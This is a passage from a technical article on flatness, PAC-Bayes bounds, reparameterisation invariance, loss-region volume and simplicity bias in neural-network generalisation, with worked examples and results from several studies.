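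Dinh and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on ReLU units. We can describe the same family of functions with different parameters. If we replace a parameter *θ* by a new one, *η*, with *θ* = *g*(*η*), the curvature at a minimum is multiplied by the square of the slope of *g*, so a suitable *g* can make any chosen minimum look flat or sharp.

This second argument doesn't apply to the KL divergence. In the one-parameter example, the wide valley has prior mass 1/8 and the narrow one has 1/1024. Stretching the axis around the narrow valley can make it look ten times as wide, but it also spreads the prior ten times as thinly there, so the valley's mass is still 1/1024. Dinh and colleagues point out that the KL divergence doesn't depend on the choice of parameters, whereas flatness does. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network, however, can change the KL divergence, because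 it moves the network to another point while the prior stays where it is.

### Each copy has its own valid bound

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, calculate the change for the two-weight network. The prior is a bell curve centred at zero with width *σ* for each weight. The posterior is centred on the trained weights, and its width for each weight equals the size of that weight. If we rescale every network drawn from the posterior by *α*, the formula for Gaussians gives a KL divergence of

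*α*²*w*<sub>1</sub>²/*σ*² + *w*<sub>2</sub>²/(*α*²*σ*²) − 1 − ln(|*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>|/*σ*²).

The table starts from the weights (1, 1) and uses a prior of width 1.

| *α* | Weights | Curvature along first weight | Curvature along second weight | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 10) | 100 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 2) | 4 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
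| 2 | (2, 0.5) | 0.25 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 10 | (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | 100 | 99 |

All five rows give valid bounds on the same test error. Rescaling doesn't change the function computed by any network drawn from the posterior, so the average training and test errors stay the same. PAC-Bayes theorems hold for all posteriors at once, so we can calculate the bound for the copy with the lowest KL divergence and apply it to the copy that training produced. In this example, the lowest-KL copy has two equally large weights. If training produced the weights (10, 0.1), we could therefore use a KL divergence of 1 nat instead of 99.

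The same calculation shows why the infinite volume does no harm. For layers of any size, rescaling a Gaussian posterior changes its KL divergence from this prior by

½*A*(*α*² − 1) + ½*C*(1/*α*² − 1) − (*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>) ln *α*.

Here *A* is the average squared distance of the first layer's weights from zero, in units of the prior's width, and *C* is the same for the second layer. The last term is the gain in plain volume. When the first layer is larger, this gain grows only logarithmically with *α*, while the penalty for moving away from the prior's centre grows as *α*², so beyond a certain point further stretching makes the bound worse.

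Rouchouse and colleagues prove that exactly one rescaling is best when the prior is a bell curve centred at zero, even if every hidden unit has its own factor. Their algorithm finds it by adjusting one unit at a time. They tested it on digit classifiers with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and on a CIFAR10 network with about 5.2 million. The best rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The theorem does not cover priors centred on the random starting weights, such as Dziugaite and Roy's.

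### Measuring flatness relative to the weights

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on many choices, such as the theorem and the prior, so researchers have also looked for a single measure of flatness that rescaling can't change.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) proposed considering sharpness together with the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the prior is centred at zero and has the same width *σ* as the posterior, the KL divergence is the squared norm divided by 2*σ*². The bound then depends on how large the weights are and on how much the training loss rises when noise of width *σ* is added to them. Sharpness controls only the rise in loss, as *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) also emphasises. In the two-weight example, the squared norm is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the second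 copy is worse on norm as well as sharpness.

However, both numbers still change with the rescaling, and the proposal doesn't settle how to combine them. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes the original test of the pair as primarily qualitative.

Neyshabur and colleagues also studied path norms, which don't change when a hidden unit is rescaled. One version multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the results. The two-weight network has a single route, so its norm is (*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>)², which is 1 for every copy. But this measures the size of the weights, not flatness. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also changes the norm without changing which class gets the highest score. Training with cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the outputs up after every example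 is correct, so the norm mostly reflects when training stopped. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divide the norm by the margin by which the correct class outscores the others.

In *Normalized Flat Minima*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) used the PAC-Bayes bound to derive a way to combine curvature and norm. Up to constant factors, the derivation is as follows.

1. Give each weight matrix its own noise width *s*, the same in the prior and the posterior. If ‖*W*‖ is the norm of the matrix, its KL divergence is ‖*W*‖²/(2*s*²).
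2. Let *H* be the sum of the curvatures along all the weights in the matrix. If the loss is quadratic, the noise raises it by ½*Hs*² on average.
3. Choose *s* to minimise ½*Hs*² + ‖*W*‖²/(2*βs*²), where *β* is the inverse temperature. The minimum is ‖*W*‖√(*H*/*β*).

Since *β* is the same for every network, the measure is ‖*W*‖√*H*, summed over the matrices. In the two-weight example, each matrix has a single weight. At (10, 0.1), the first matrix contributes 10 × √0.01 = 1 and the second contributes 0.1 × √100 = 1. Both contributions are the same at (1, 1).

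This version still fails if we rescale hidden units separately. Suppose the network has two hidden units, both active on the training example, all four weights are 1, and the output matches the label. Each matrix then has a squared norm of 2 and a total curvature of 2, so it contributes 2. If we now multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the function doesn't change, but the first matrix has a squared norm of 101 and a total curvature of 1.01, so its contribution rises to 10.1. Tsuzuku and colleagues remove this dependence too by giving each row and each column of a matrix its own factor and using the products of these factors as the noise variances.

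The final measure relies on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Choosing the widths after training also requires a prior over the possible widths, and the penalty for that choice grows with the number of rows and columns, which is still far smaller than the number of weights. The measure ranks networks but does not guarantee a limit on test error.

Henning Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness measure uses a similar idea. According to Zhang, Reid and colleagues, the 2019 version multiplies a layer's curvature by its squared norm, so the measure stays the same when whole layers are rescaled but can change when single units are. In the example with two hidden units, this product rises from 4 to 102.

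A simpler remedy is to make the noise proportional to the weights. If we multiply *w*<sub>1</sub> by 1 + *e*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> by 1 + *e*<sub>2</sub>, the product *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> changes by the same factor in every rescaled copy of the network. But a weight of exactly zero gets no noise, however sensitive the network is to it. When Fan and colleagues measure volumes, they avoid most of this problem by scaling the noise to the norm of a whole group of weights.

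### Measuring flatness relative to the predictions

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) compares the curvature of the loss with how fast the network's predictions change. The Fisher information matrix *G* describes how much a small change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. The paper's measure is the trace of *G*<sup>−1</sup>*H*, where *H* is now the full Hessian. A smooth, invertible change of parameters transforms both matrices in the same way at a minimum of the loss, so the trace there stays the same.

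The proof requires *G* to have an inverse, but *G* is not invertible in a ReLU network. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the weights without changing any prediction, so *G* is zero in that direction. Dinh and colleagues had already noted this difficulty in 2017. In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of *G* and add a small constant to it, and acknowledge that the result is not exactly invariant.

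Even if we leave out the directions where *G* is zero, the measure may not distinguish between solutions. When a network fits its training data perfectly and the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix on those data. The trace then counts the directions in which the predictions change. In the two-weight example it is 1 for every copy, and it would still be 1 if the correct output were 5 instead of 1.

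Ahmed and colleagues also present a PAC-Bayes bound based on their measure, but its proof contains an error. In each direction, a posterior of width *s* contributes ½(*s*²/*σ*² − 1 − ln(*s*²/*σ*²)) nats to the KL divergence from a prior of width *σ*. The proof replaces this term with ½*s*²/*σ*², as if that were always at least as large, but it is smaller whenever *s*²/*σ*² is below 1/*e*, about 0.37. For a width of *σ*/100, the correct term is 4.1 nats and the replacement is 0.00005. The proof therefore drops the penalty for a narrow posterior, which is the penalty that flatness reduces. The final formula also has sharpness in the denominator, so the bound gets lower as sharpness increases, the opposite of what they conclude from it.

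A measure that rescaling can't change may still fail to predict test error. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied the flattest of all the solutions that fit the data. Rescaling can't make these solutions any flatter, so the choice between rescaled copies of the same function is no longer arbitrary. They proved that flatness implies good generalisation for some two-layer ReLU networks and data distributions, but for others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly.

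### Counting functions instead of parameter settings

The most thorough repair is to treat all the settings that compute the same function as one object. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, split the KL divergence accordingly. The probability of a setting *w* under the posterior is the probability of its function *f*, times the probability of *w* among the settings that compute *f*. The same is true under the prior, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

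ln(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) = ln(*Q*(*f*)/*P*(*f*)) + ln(*Q*(*w*|*f*)/*P*(*w*|*f*)).

By the standard chain rule, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior over weights is the sum of two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the distributions over functions that they induce. The second is the KL divergence between their conditional distributions over the weight settings that compute a given function, averaged over functions drawn from the posterior.

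The bound needs only the part of the KL divergence that concerns functions. Training and test error depend only on the function, so we can apply the PAC-Bayes theorem with functions as the hypotheses. We could get the same result in parameter space by spreading the posterior over each function's parameter settings in the same proportions as the prior. The errors would stay the same, and the part of the KL divergence that concerns settings would be zero.

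Suppose the wide and narrow valleys in the one-parameter example compute the same function. The KL divergence from the prior is 3 bits for a posterior restricted to the wide valley and 10 bits for one restricted to the narrow valley. The function's total prior mass is 1/8 + 1/1024, so specifying the function accounts for 2.99 bits in both cases. For the narrow valley, the other 7.01 bits only specify which valley the network is in, which has no effect on its predictions.

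Honavar and colleagues stress that this is a way to interpret the existing bound, not a new one. Their analysis requires functions to be exactly identical, and they leave practical ways to estimate the two parts to future work. Rouchouse and colleagues tried a partial version for ReLU networks that replaces the weights with their signs and with the products of the weights along every route through the network. The resulting KL divergence is generally too hard to compute, because a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian and different routes share weights. But it is never larger than the KL divergence of the best rescaled copy, which gives a computable upper limit.

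For a single function *f*, the part that concerns functions is ln(1/*P*(*f*)), where *P*(*f*) is the function volume. Rescaling can't change this number, because *P*(*f*) includes every setting of the weights that computes *f*, and rescaling only moves the network from one of these settings to another. Along the curve *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> = 1, for example, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ranges from 2 to infinity, but the function and its volume stay the same. Zhang, Reid and colleagues therefore regard flatness as an imperfect local measure of function volume. In practice they define a function by the labels it gives to a particular set of training and test images.

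Function volume still depends on the prior and the architecture. In the two-weight network, the settings with positive weights and a product between 0.9 and 1.1 cover an infinite area, but their mass is only 1.3% under a bell-shaped prior of width 1 and about 0.15% under one of width ½. A network that computes *v* max(*x*, 0) with a single weight *v* can produce the same functions, and their mass is 4.8% under a prior of width 1. Zhang, Reid and colleagues normally use the distribution of the random starting weights as the prior, so *P*(*f*) is the probability that an untrained network computes *f*. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but changing the spread of the starting weights still changes the volume of every function.

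## Do flatter or larger regions go with better test accuracy?

Flatter or larger regions often go with better test accuracy, but not reliably. When researchers keep the training data fixed and vary something like the batch size, the flatter solutions usually predict better. Networks deliberately trained to predict badly also end up in much smaller regions than ordinary networks do. But a different optimiser, a longer training run or a larger training set can remove or reverse this pattern.

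### Small batches and flat minima

The best-known evidence concerns batch size, the number of training examples SGD uses to calculate each step. Engineers had noticed that large batches often led to worse test accuracy. To find out why, Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. They trained each network five times at each batch size, continuing until the loss stopped falling. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

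To measure sharpness, they search for the highest loss they can reach by changing each weight *w* by at most 0.001 × (|*w*| + 1). Sharpness is the rise in loss divided by one plus the original loss, as a percentage.

| Data and network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
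| TIMIT speech, fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR10, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR10, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR100, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR100, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate in all six pairs, but how much sharpness rose poorly predicts how much accuracy fell. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. For the deep CIFAR100 network, sharpness rose only 33-fold and accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

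Keskar and colleagues suggest that small batches make the training steps noisy enough to move the parameters out of sharp minima. But they found that data augmentation and two other changes to large-batch training recovered some of the accuracy, even though the solutions were still relatively sharp.

Large batches also mean fewer training steps. One pass through CIFAR10 takes 196 steps with batches of 256 images and only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed closing the accuracy gap by training longer. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes experiments that traced the gap to the smaller number of steps and eliminated it by adjusting that number. Large batches therefore don't have to reduce accuracy.

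### Ranking thousands of networks

A study that varies only batch size can't show whether flatness matters, because batch size might affect flatness and test accuracy separately. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this problem by varying batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and stopped each at a set training loss. Then they tested 40 measures of complexity, including sharpness, weight norms and quantities from PAC-Bayes bounds.

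Their score is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A measure can score well overall by tracking just one setting, so a second version compares only networks that differ in a single setting, then averages over the settings. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth but otherwise at random would score 0.36 on all pairs and only 0.11 on the controlled version.

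Sharpness measures, including those from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many measures based on weight norms correlated negatively with the generalisation gap.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) judged measures by their worst performance, because an average can hide serious failures. They trained thousands of networks on the same two collections of images, varying width, depth, learning rate and the size of the training set, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. No measure did better than a coin flip by this standard, because each one always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of settings.

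Most measures predicted the effect of more training data well. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any of them, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked across a large fraction of the conditions tested.

Dziugaite and colleagues also give an example of how a quantity can track test error without affecting it. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin. One bound on its test error depends on the length of its weight vector, because training produces a short vector when the margin is wide. But doubling the vector after training doesn't change any classification. Flatness could be similar, since the rescaling of a ReLU network changes flatness without changing any prediction.

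### When flatness fails and function volume doesn't

Zhang, Reid and colleagues compared flatness with function volume, a function's total prior mass. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 500 training images, and cars from cats with 5,000. They also added wrongly labelled images to the training set, up to the number of correctly labelled ones, to get networks with no training errors but a wide range of test errors.

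With plain SGD, flatter solutions tended to have lower test error, but with a lot of scatter. The relationship broke down in fully connected networks trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for flat regions. The choice of optimiser changed flatness but hardly affected test error. The relationship weakened less in ResNet-50, a large convolutional network. The logarithm of function volume correlated closely with test error under every optimiser.

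Flatness also depends on when training stops. One of the MNIST networks stopped making training errors after 140 passes through the data. From then on, the function it computed and that function's volume stayed the same, but the solution kept getting flatter as the cross-entropy loss fell.

The result for function volume has limits. Zhang, Reid and colleagues could not measure the volume directly, so they estimated it with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. The wrong labels also make the test easier than ranking networks whose test accuracies differ by only a point or two. A function that fits many wrong labels is usually complicated, so any reasonable measure of complexity should detect it. Jiang and colleagues had warned that correlations from networks trained with different shares of random labels may not hold in ordinary cases.

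Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues studied modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar write in *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) that Andriushchenko's team found that the correlation between sharpness and generalisation depends on the model. Fan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that flatter solutions sometimes generalise worse.

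### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to find flat solutions. It minimises the highest loss within a small distance *ρ* of the current weights, rather than the loss at the weights themselves. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance *ρ* in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

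The motivation comes from PAC-Bayes. If the posterior is a bell curve around the trained weights, the bound contains the average training loss under random noise. In *d* dimensions, noise of width *s* nearly always has a length close to *s*√*d*. If *ρ* is slightly larger than *s*√*d*, the highest loss within distance *ρ* of the trained weights is at least as large as the average loss, apart from the effect of rare longer draws. Replacing the average with this maximum, plus a small correction for those draws, therefore gives a valid but weaker bound.

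In high dimension, a random step can raise the loss much less than the worst step of the same length. If the loss is quadratic, a random step of length *ρ* raises it by ½*ρ*² times the average curvature, while the worst step raises it by ½*ρ*² times the largest curvature. Suppose 1,000 out of a million directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat. The worst step then raises the loss 1,000 times as much as a typical random step. The worst step would have the same effect if only one direction were curved, or all million, but the KL divergence would be very different because it depends mostly on the number of curved directions. A solution that is flat by SAM's worst-step measure can therefore still have a poor PAC-Bayes bound.

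In experiments by Fan and colleagues, SAM found solutions with larger volumes and better test accuracy than AdamW, a variant of Adam. On MNIST, SAM's accuracy gain was small, at 97.8% against 97.7% with the full training set and 67.8% against 67.5% with 60 training images. Plain SGD was slightly more accurate than both, at 97.9% and 68.1%, although its solutions generally had smaller volumes than AdamW's.

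Wen and colleagues found cases where some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. In some of these cases, sharpness-minimising algorithms still find solutions that generalise well, so flatness alone can't explain why these algorithms help.

### Recent theory

Vardhan and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions generalise under certain conditions. They assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and the labels come from a multi-index model, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input. The network has two layers and enough hidden units to fit the data perfectly. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights.

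Rescaling hidden units can flatten a solution only up to a point. In a ReLU network with *d* inputs and incoming weight vectors of length 1, rescaling can reduce sharpness to roughly √*d* times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights, but no lower. If the hidden units point away from the directions that matter, the network needs much larger outgoing weights to fit the labels. With *n* training examples, these solutions are at least about √*n* times as sharp as the flattest possible one, however one rescales them.

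All the flattest solutions generalise if there is also very little label noise and a network of this kind can approximate the true function very closely. With the 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units used in the experiments, the standard deviation of the noise can be at most about 0.0006, while the labels are of order 1. In experiments where the labels depended on only one direction, the flattest solution generalised with every activation except ReLU.

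Vardhan and colleagues see no conflict with the counterexample by Wen and colleagues, which uses inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 rather than drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The theorem by Vardhan and colleagues also covers only the flattest solutions, and training may well stop at one of intermediate flatness.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, use flatness in information-theoretic bounds, which are related to PAC-Bayes bounds. These replace the KL divergence with the mutual information between the training set and the final weights, which measures how strongly the weights depend on the data. Such a bound is equivalent to a PAC-Bayes bound with the best possible prior, averaged over training sets.

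An earlier bound of this type, by Wang and Mao, got larger when the batch size went down, even though the real generalisation gap got smaller. Peng and colleagues prove a bound that depends more directly on curvature. It is lower if the solutions are flat and if the final weights, when training is repeated on different data, vary mainly along flat directions. They trained six copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR10 at each of several batch sizes and learning rates. The new bound followed the gap as either setting changed, and was much tighter than the old one.

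But most of the new bound's value came from a term containing the gradient of the loss on new data, which Peng and colleagues had to estimate from held-out images. The bound therefore can't guarantee a network's performance from its training data alone, and is weak evidence that flatness by itself accounts for the gap.

### Measuring the region itself

A few curvatures say little about the size of a whole region. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, estimated volume directly:

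1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until the training loss exceeds 0.1, and record the distance *r*.
3. Repeat for 3,000 directions and average *r*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of parameters.
4. Multiply by the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1.

One study compared ordinary networks with poisoned ones. A poisoned network is trained to label the training set correctly and to get a second set of examples wrong. It ends up with almost no training errors, but its test accuracy is poor because both sets come from the same source.

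Such solutions are easy to find. On a toy problem with two classes of points in a spiral, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from many places along the path of an ordinary SGD run and always found a bad solution nearby. On SVHN, they trained two ResNet-18s from the same starting weights, one ordinarily and one with poisoning. Both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network had a test accuracy of 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%.

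The regions around the good SVHN solutions were at least 10<sup>10,000</sup> times larger than those around the bad ones. In high dimensions, a small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 had 269,722 parameters. For a network of that size, increasing a region's radius by 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10<sup>11,000</sup>.

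The difference looks much smaller in a PAC-Bayes bound. With 60,000 examples, reducing the prior mass by a factor of 10<sup>10,000</sup> would raise an upper limit on test error from almost zero to 32%.

### Why random directions miss most of the volume

The estimator is correct on average, but with any realistic number of random directions its estimate is almost always far too low. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean of the half-widths. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the narrow ones keep the distance to the edge short, almost always about 1.4. The estimate is therefore about 1.4<sup>1,000,000</sup> times the volume of the unit ball, when the true volume is 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> times. This is too low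 by about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

The estimate misses the volume in extremely rare directions that lie almost entirely along the wide axes, because no feasible sample contains them. Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the volume by *m* orders of magnitude or more is at most 10<sup>−*m*</sup>, so in practice the estimate is a lower limit on the volume.

The method also counts only points connected to the trained weights by a straight line that stays inside the region, so it misses parts around a bend.

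Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimator by stretching the random directions towards the flatter axes and correcting for the stretching. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal stretch turns the region into a ball, so every sample gives the exact volume. For a large network, they approximate this stretch from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps for each weight. Because overestimates are so unlikely, when two stretches give different estimates, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate.

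They also estimated the region's mass under the distribution of the random starting weights, instead of its plain volume. Their region contains the parameter settings whose predictions differ from the trained network's by an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats on held-out inputs.

### The probability of drawing a language model at random

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated mass was about 10<sup>−360,000,000</sup>, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. An uncompressed file that stores each parameter as an ordinary 32-bit number is smaller than that. A uniform prior over all such files would give this exact network about 10<sup>60,000,000</sup> times as much mass as the estimate gives a whole region around it.

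So the estimate is very loose as a measure of the model's complexity. This may be because even the improved method misses most of the region, or because training moved many weights far from zero, where the starting distribution has very little mass. In the second case, the estimate could be accurate, but the starting distribution would be a poor prior for a PAC-Bayes bound. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

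Comparisons between networks may still be informative if the errors are similar. Scherlis and Belrose trained an ordinary and a poisoned ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR10. The poisoned network had the smaller region at the end of training, in line with Huang and colleagues' results, but the larger one for much of the run. The order changed after about 30,000 steps, around when the poisoned network's loss on ordinary validation images began to diverge strongly from its loss on the poison set.

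They think the poison at first only slowed learning. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, as it did throughout Pythia's training, so a network that has learned less has a larger region. A larger region is therefore a sign of better generalisation only among networks that already fit their training data.

### More data leads to smaller regions

In the poisoning experiments, the bad networks had to fit more examples than the good ones, so their regions might have been smaller for that reason alone. Fan and colleagues separated the two effects by adding correctly labelled examples instead. They trained networks on different fractions of the same data set, then measured the volume around each solution using only the smaller training sets. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so one can compare its volume with that of a network trained on just those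 60.

They used Huang and colleagues' estimator with 500 directions and the same loss limit. Measured on the 60 images, the network trained on only those images had a larger region than the network trained on the full training set, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. On CIFAR10, networks trained on 50 images had larger regions than networks trained on all 50,000, but their test accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 52.8%.

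For both data sets and every training set size, the solution trained on exactly a given set of images had the largest region of all the solutions that fit that set. Solutions trained on more data had smaller regions and predicted better. The result did not depend on the exact loss limit, and 50 directions gave the same trends as 500. Most simpler measures of width, such as the average distance to the edge, gave the same order for MNIST and CIFAR10.

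Regions also shrank as the training set grew. The largest distance to the edge fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples. The last column of the table follows from the fitted powers.

| Network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data | Radius left after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 66% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 82% |
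| CIFAR10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 46% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 58% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters. When the training set grows from 60 to 60,000 images, the region's radius shrinks to 28% of its original value, which reduces the estimated volume by a factor of about 10<sup>129,000</sup>. Test accuracy rises by 30 percentage points over the same range.

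Most small regions seem to contain bad solutions, but some contain solutions that are better than any in the large regions. Fan and colleagues also trained poisoned networks on MNIST and CIFAR10, and found that adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the region much more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. The difference was usually noticeable when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to about 3% of the training set. With the training set fixed, smaller batches led to larger regions and better accuracy on MNIST, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

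Two tasks, the spiral problem and arithmetic modulo 97, did not follow the pattern. The solution that training found sometimes had a smaller volume than solutions from larger training sets, but the differences were no bigger than those between runs with different random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many similar small regions, which together have a large volume.

Networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97 also gave a counterexample, with no change in the data. These networks show grokking, which means they fit their training examples early but learn to predict new ones only much later. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply, and the region shrank steadily. Earlier studies had found that networks end up with a simple algorithm in this task, so the final solution is simple as a function even though it is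 sharp in parameter space.

### A wrong ranking and a valid bound

These results contradict the claim that flatter solutions always predict better. They are consistent with the PAC-Bayes theorem, which puts an upper limit on test error but doesn't rank solutions by their actual test error.

Invented prior masses for the MNIST networks can illustrate this. Suppose that, measured on the 60 images, the region around the network trained on only those images has a mass of 10<sup>−10</sup>, and the region around the network trained on 60,000 has a mass of 10<sup>−100</sup>. If all the settings in both regions classify the 60 images correctly, the Langford-Seeger bound limits test error to 38% for the first network and 98% for the second. The measured test errors were 32.5% and 2.3%. Both are below their limits, but the more accurate network has the higher limit.

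With all 60,000 images as the training set, the network trained on 60 gets about a third of them wrong, so its region no longer counts as a region of good solutions. The other network still fits the data, but its region is smaller than before because it has to fit more examples. If its mass is now 10<sup>−1,000</sup>, the KL divergence is ten times as large, but the bound divides it by a thousand times as many examples. The limit on test error therefore falls from 98% to 3.8%, even though the region is smaller.

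## Why would simple functions fill more of parameter space?

A simple function can fill a large part of parameter space because a network can compute it with most of its weights set to almost any value. In experiments on small networks, random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The strength of this bias depends on the network's design, and the bias only helps the network generalise if the function to be learned is simple in the same sense.

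Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, define the parameter-function map, which takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Drawing parameters from a prior therefore also draws a function *f*, with a probability *P*(*f*) equal to its function volume. Because many settings can produce the same function, even a uniform prior over settings can heavily favour some functions, giving more probability to those that more settings produce.

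### Counting the weights that matter

Take a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, 1,000 hidden units and one output whose sign gives the class. Without biases, it has 785,000 weights. Suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a much smaller network, with only 10 hidden units, labels every image correctly. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. They count the settings with which the student computes the teacher's function:

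1. Ten of the student's hidden units copy the teacher's. This fixes 7,840 incoming and 10 outgoing weights.
2. The outgoing weights of the other 990 hidden units are zero, so these units have no effect on the output.
3. The remaining 776,160 weights lead into units that have no effect, so they can take any value.

A random student meets these conditions with probability 3<sup>−8,840</sup>, so the KL divergence is 9,712 nats. The table gives the resulting limits from the Langford-Seeger bound for 60,000 training examples.

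| What has to be specified | Weights fixed | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own weights | 7,850 | 8,624 | 13.4% |
| The teacher's function, in a student with 1,000 hidden units | 8,840 | 9,712 | 15.0% |
| The teacher's function, in a student with 10,000 hidden units | 17,840 | 19,599 | 27.9% |
| Every weight of the student with 1,000 hidden units | 785,000 | 862,411 | almost 100% |

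Making the network a hundred times wider than the teacher raises the limit by only 1.6 percentage points, because each extra hidden unit adds one weight that must be zero and 784 that can take any value. The ten copied units could also be any ten of the 1,000, in any order, which multiplies the number of settings by about 10<sup>30</sup> but saves only 69 nats.

The limit also holds for a random student that fits the training data, whether or not it computes the teacher's function. Suppose we draw random students until one fits, a procedure called guess-and-check. If a single draw computes the teacher's function with probability *p*, we will need about 1/*p* draws at most, so we are in effect choosing from a list of about 1/*p* functions drawn up before we saw the data. The bound for a finite class then applies, with ln(1/*p*) as the complexity. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the test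 error of the chosen network is below *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if the number of training examples is more than

(ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/*δ*)) / *ε*.

In the example, this gives a limit of 16.2% for *δ* = 0.05. Bad solutions become extremely rare just above the limit. By a corollary of the theorem, students with a test error of 20% or more almost certainly make up less than 10<sup>−165</sup> of the prior mass that fits the data.

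Deeper networks need more zeros. If the student has a second hidden layer, each of the ten copied units in that layer must have zero weights from the 990 unwanted units in the first, which takes 9,900 zeros. Buzaglo and colleagues get a much better result for networks in which every hidden unit has its own scaling factor, as in some common designs, because setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off for the whole next layer.

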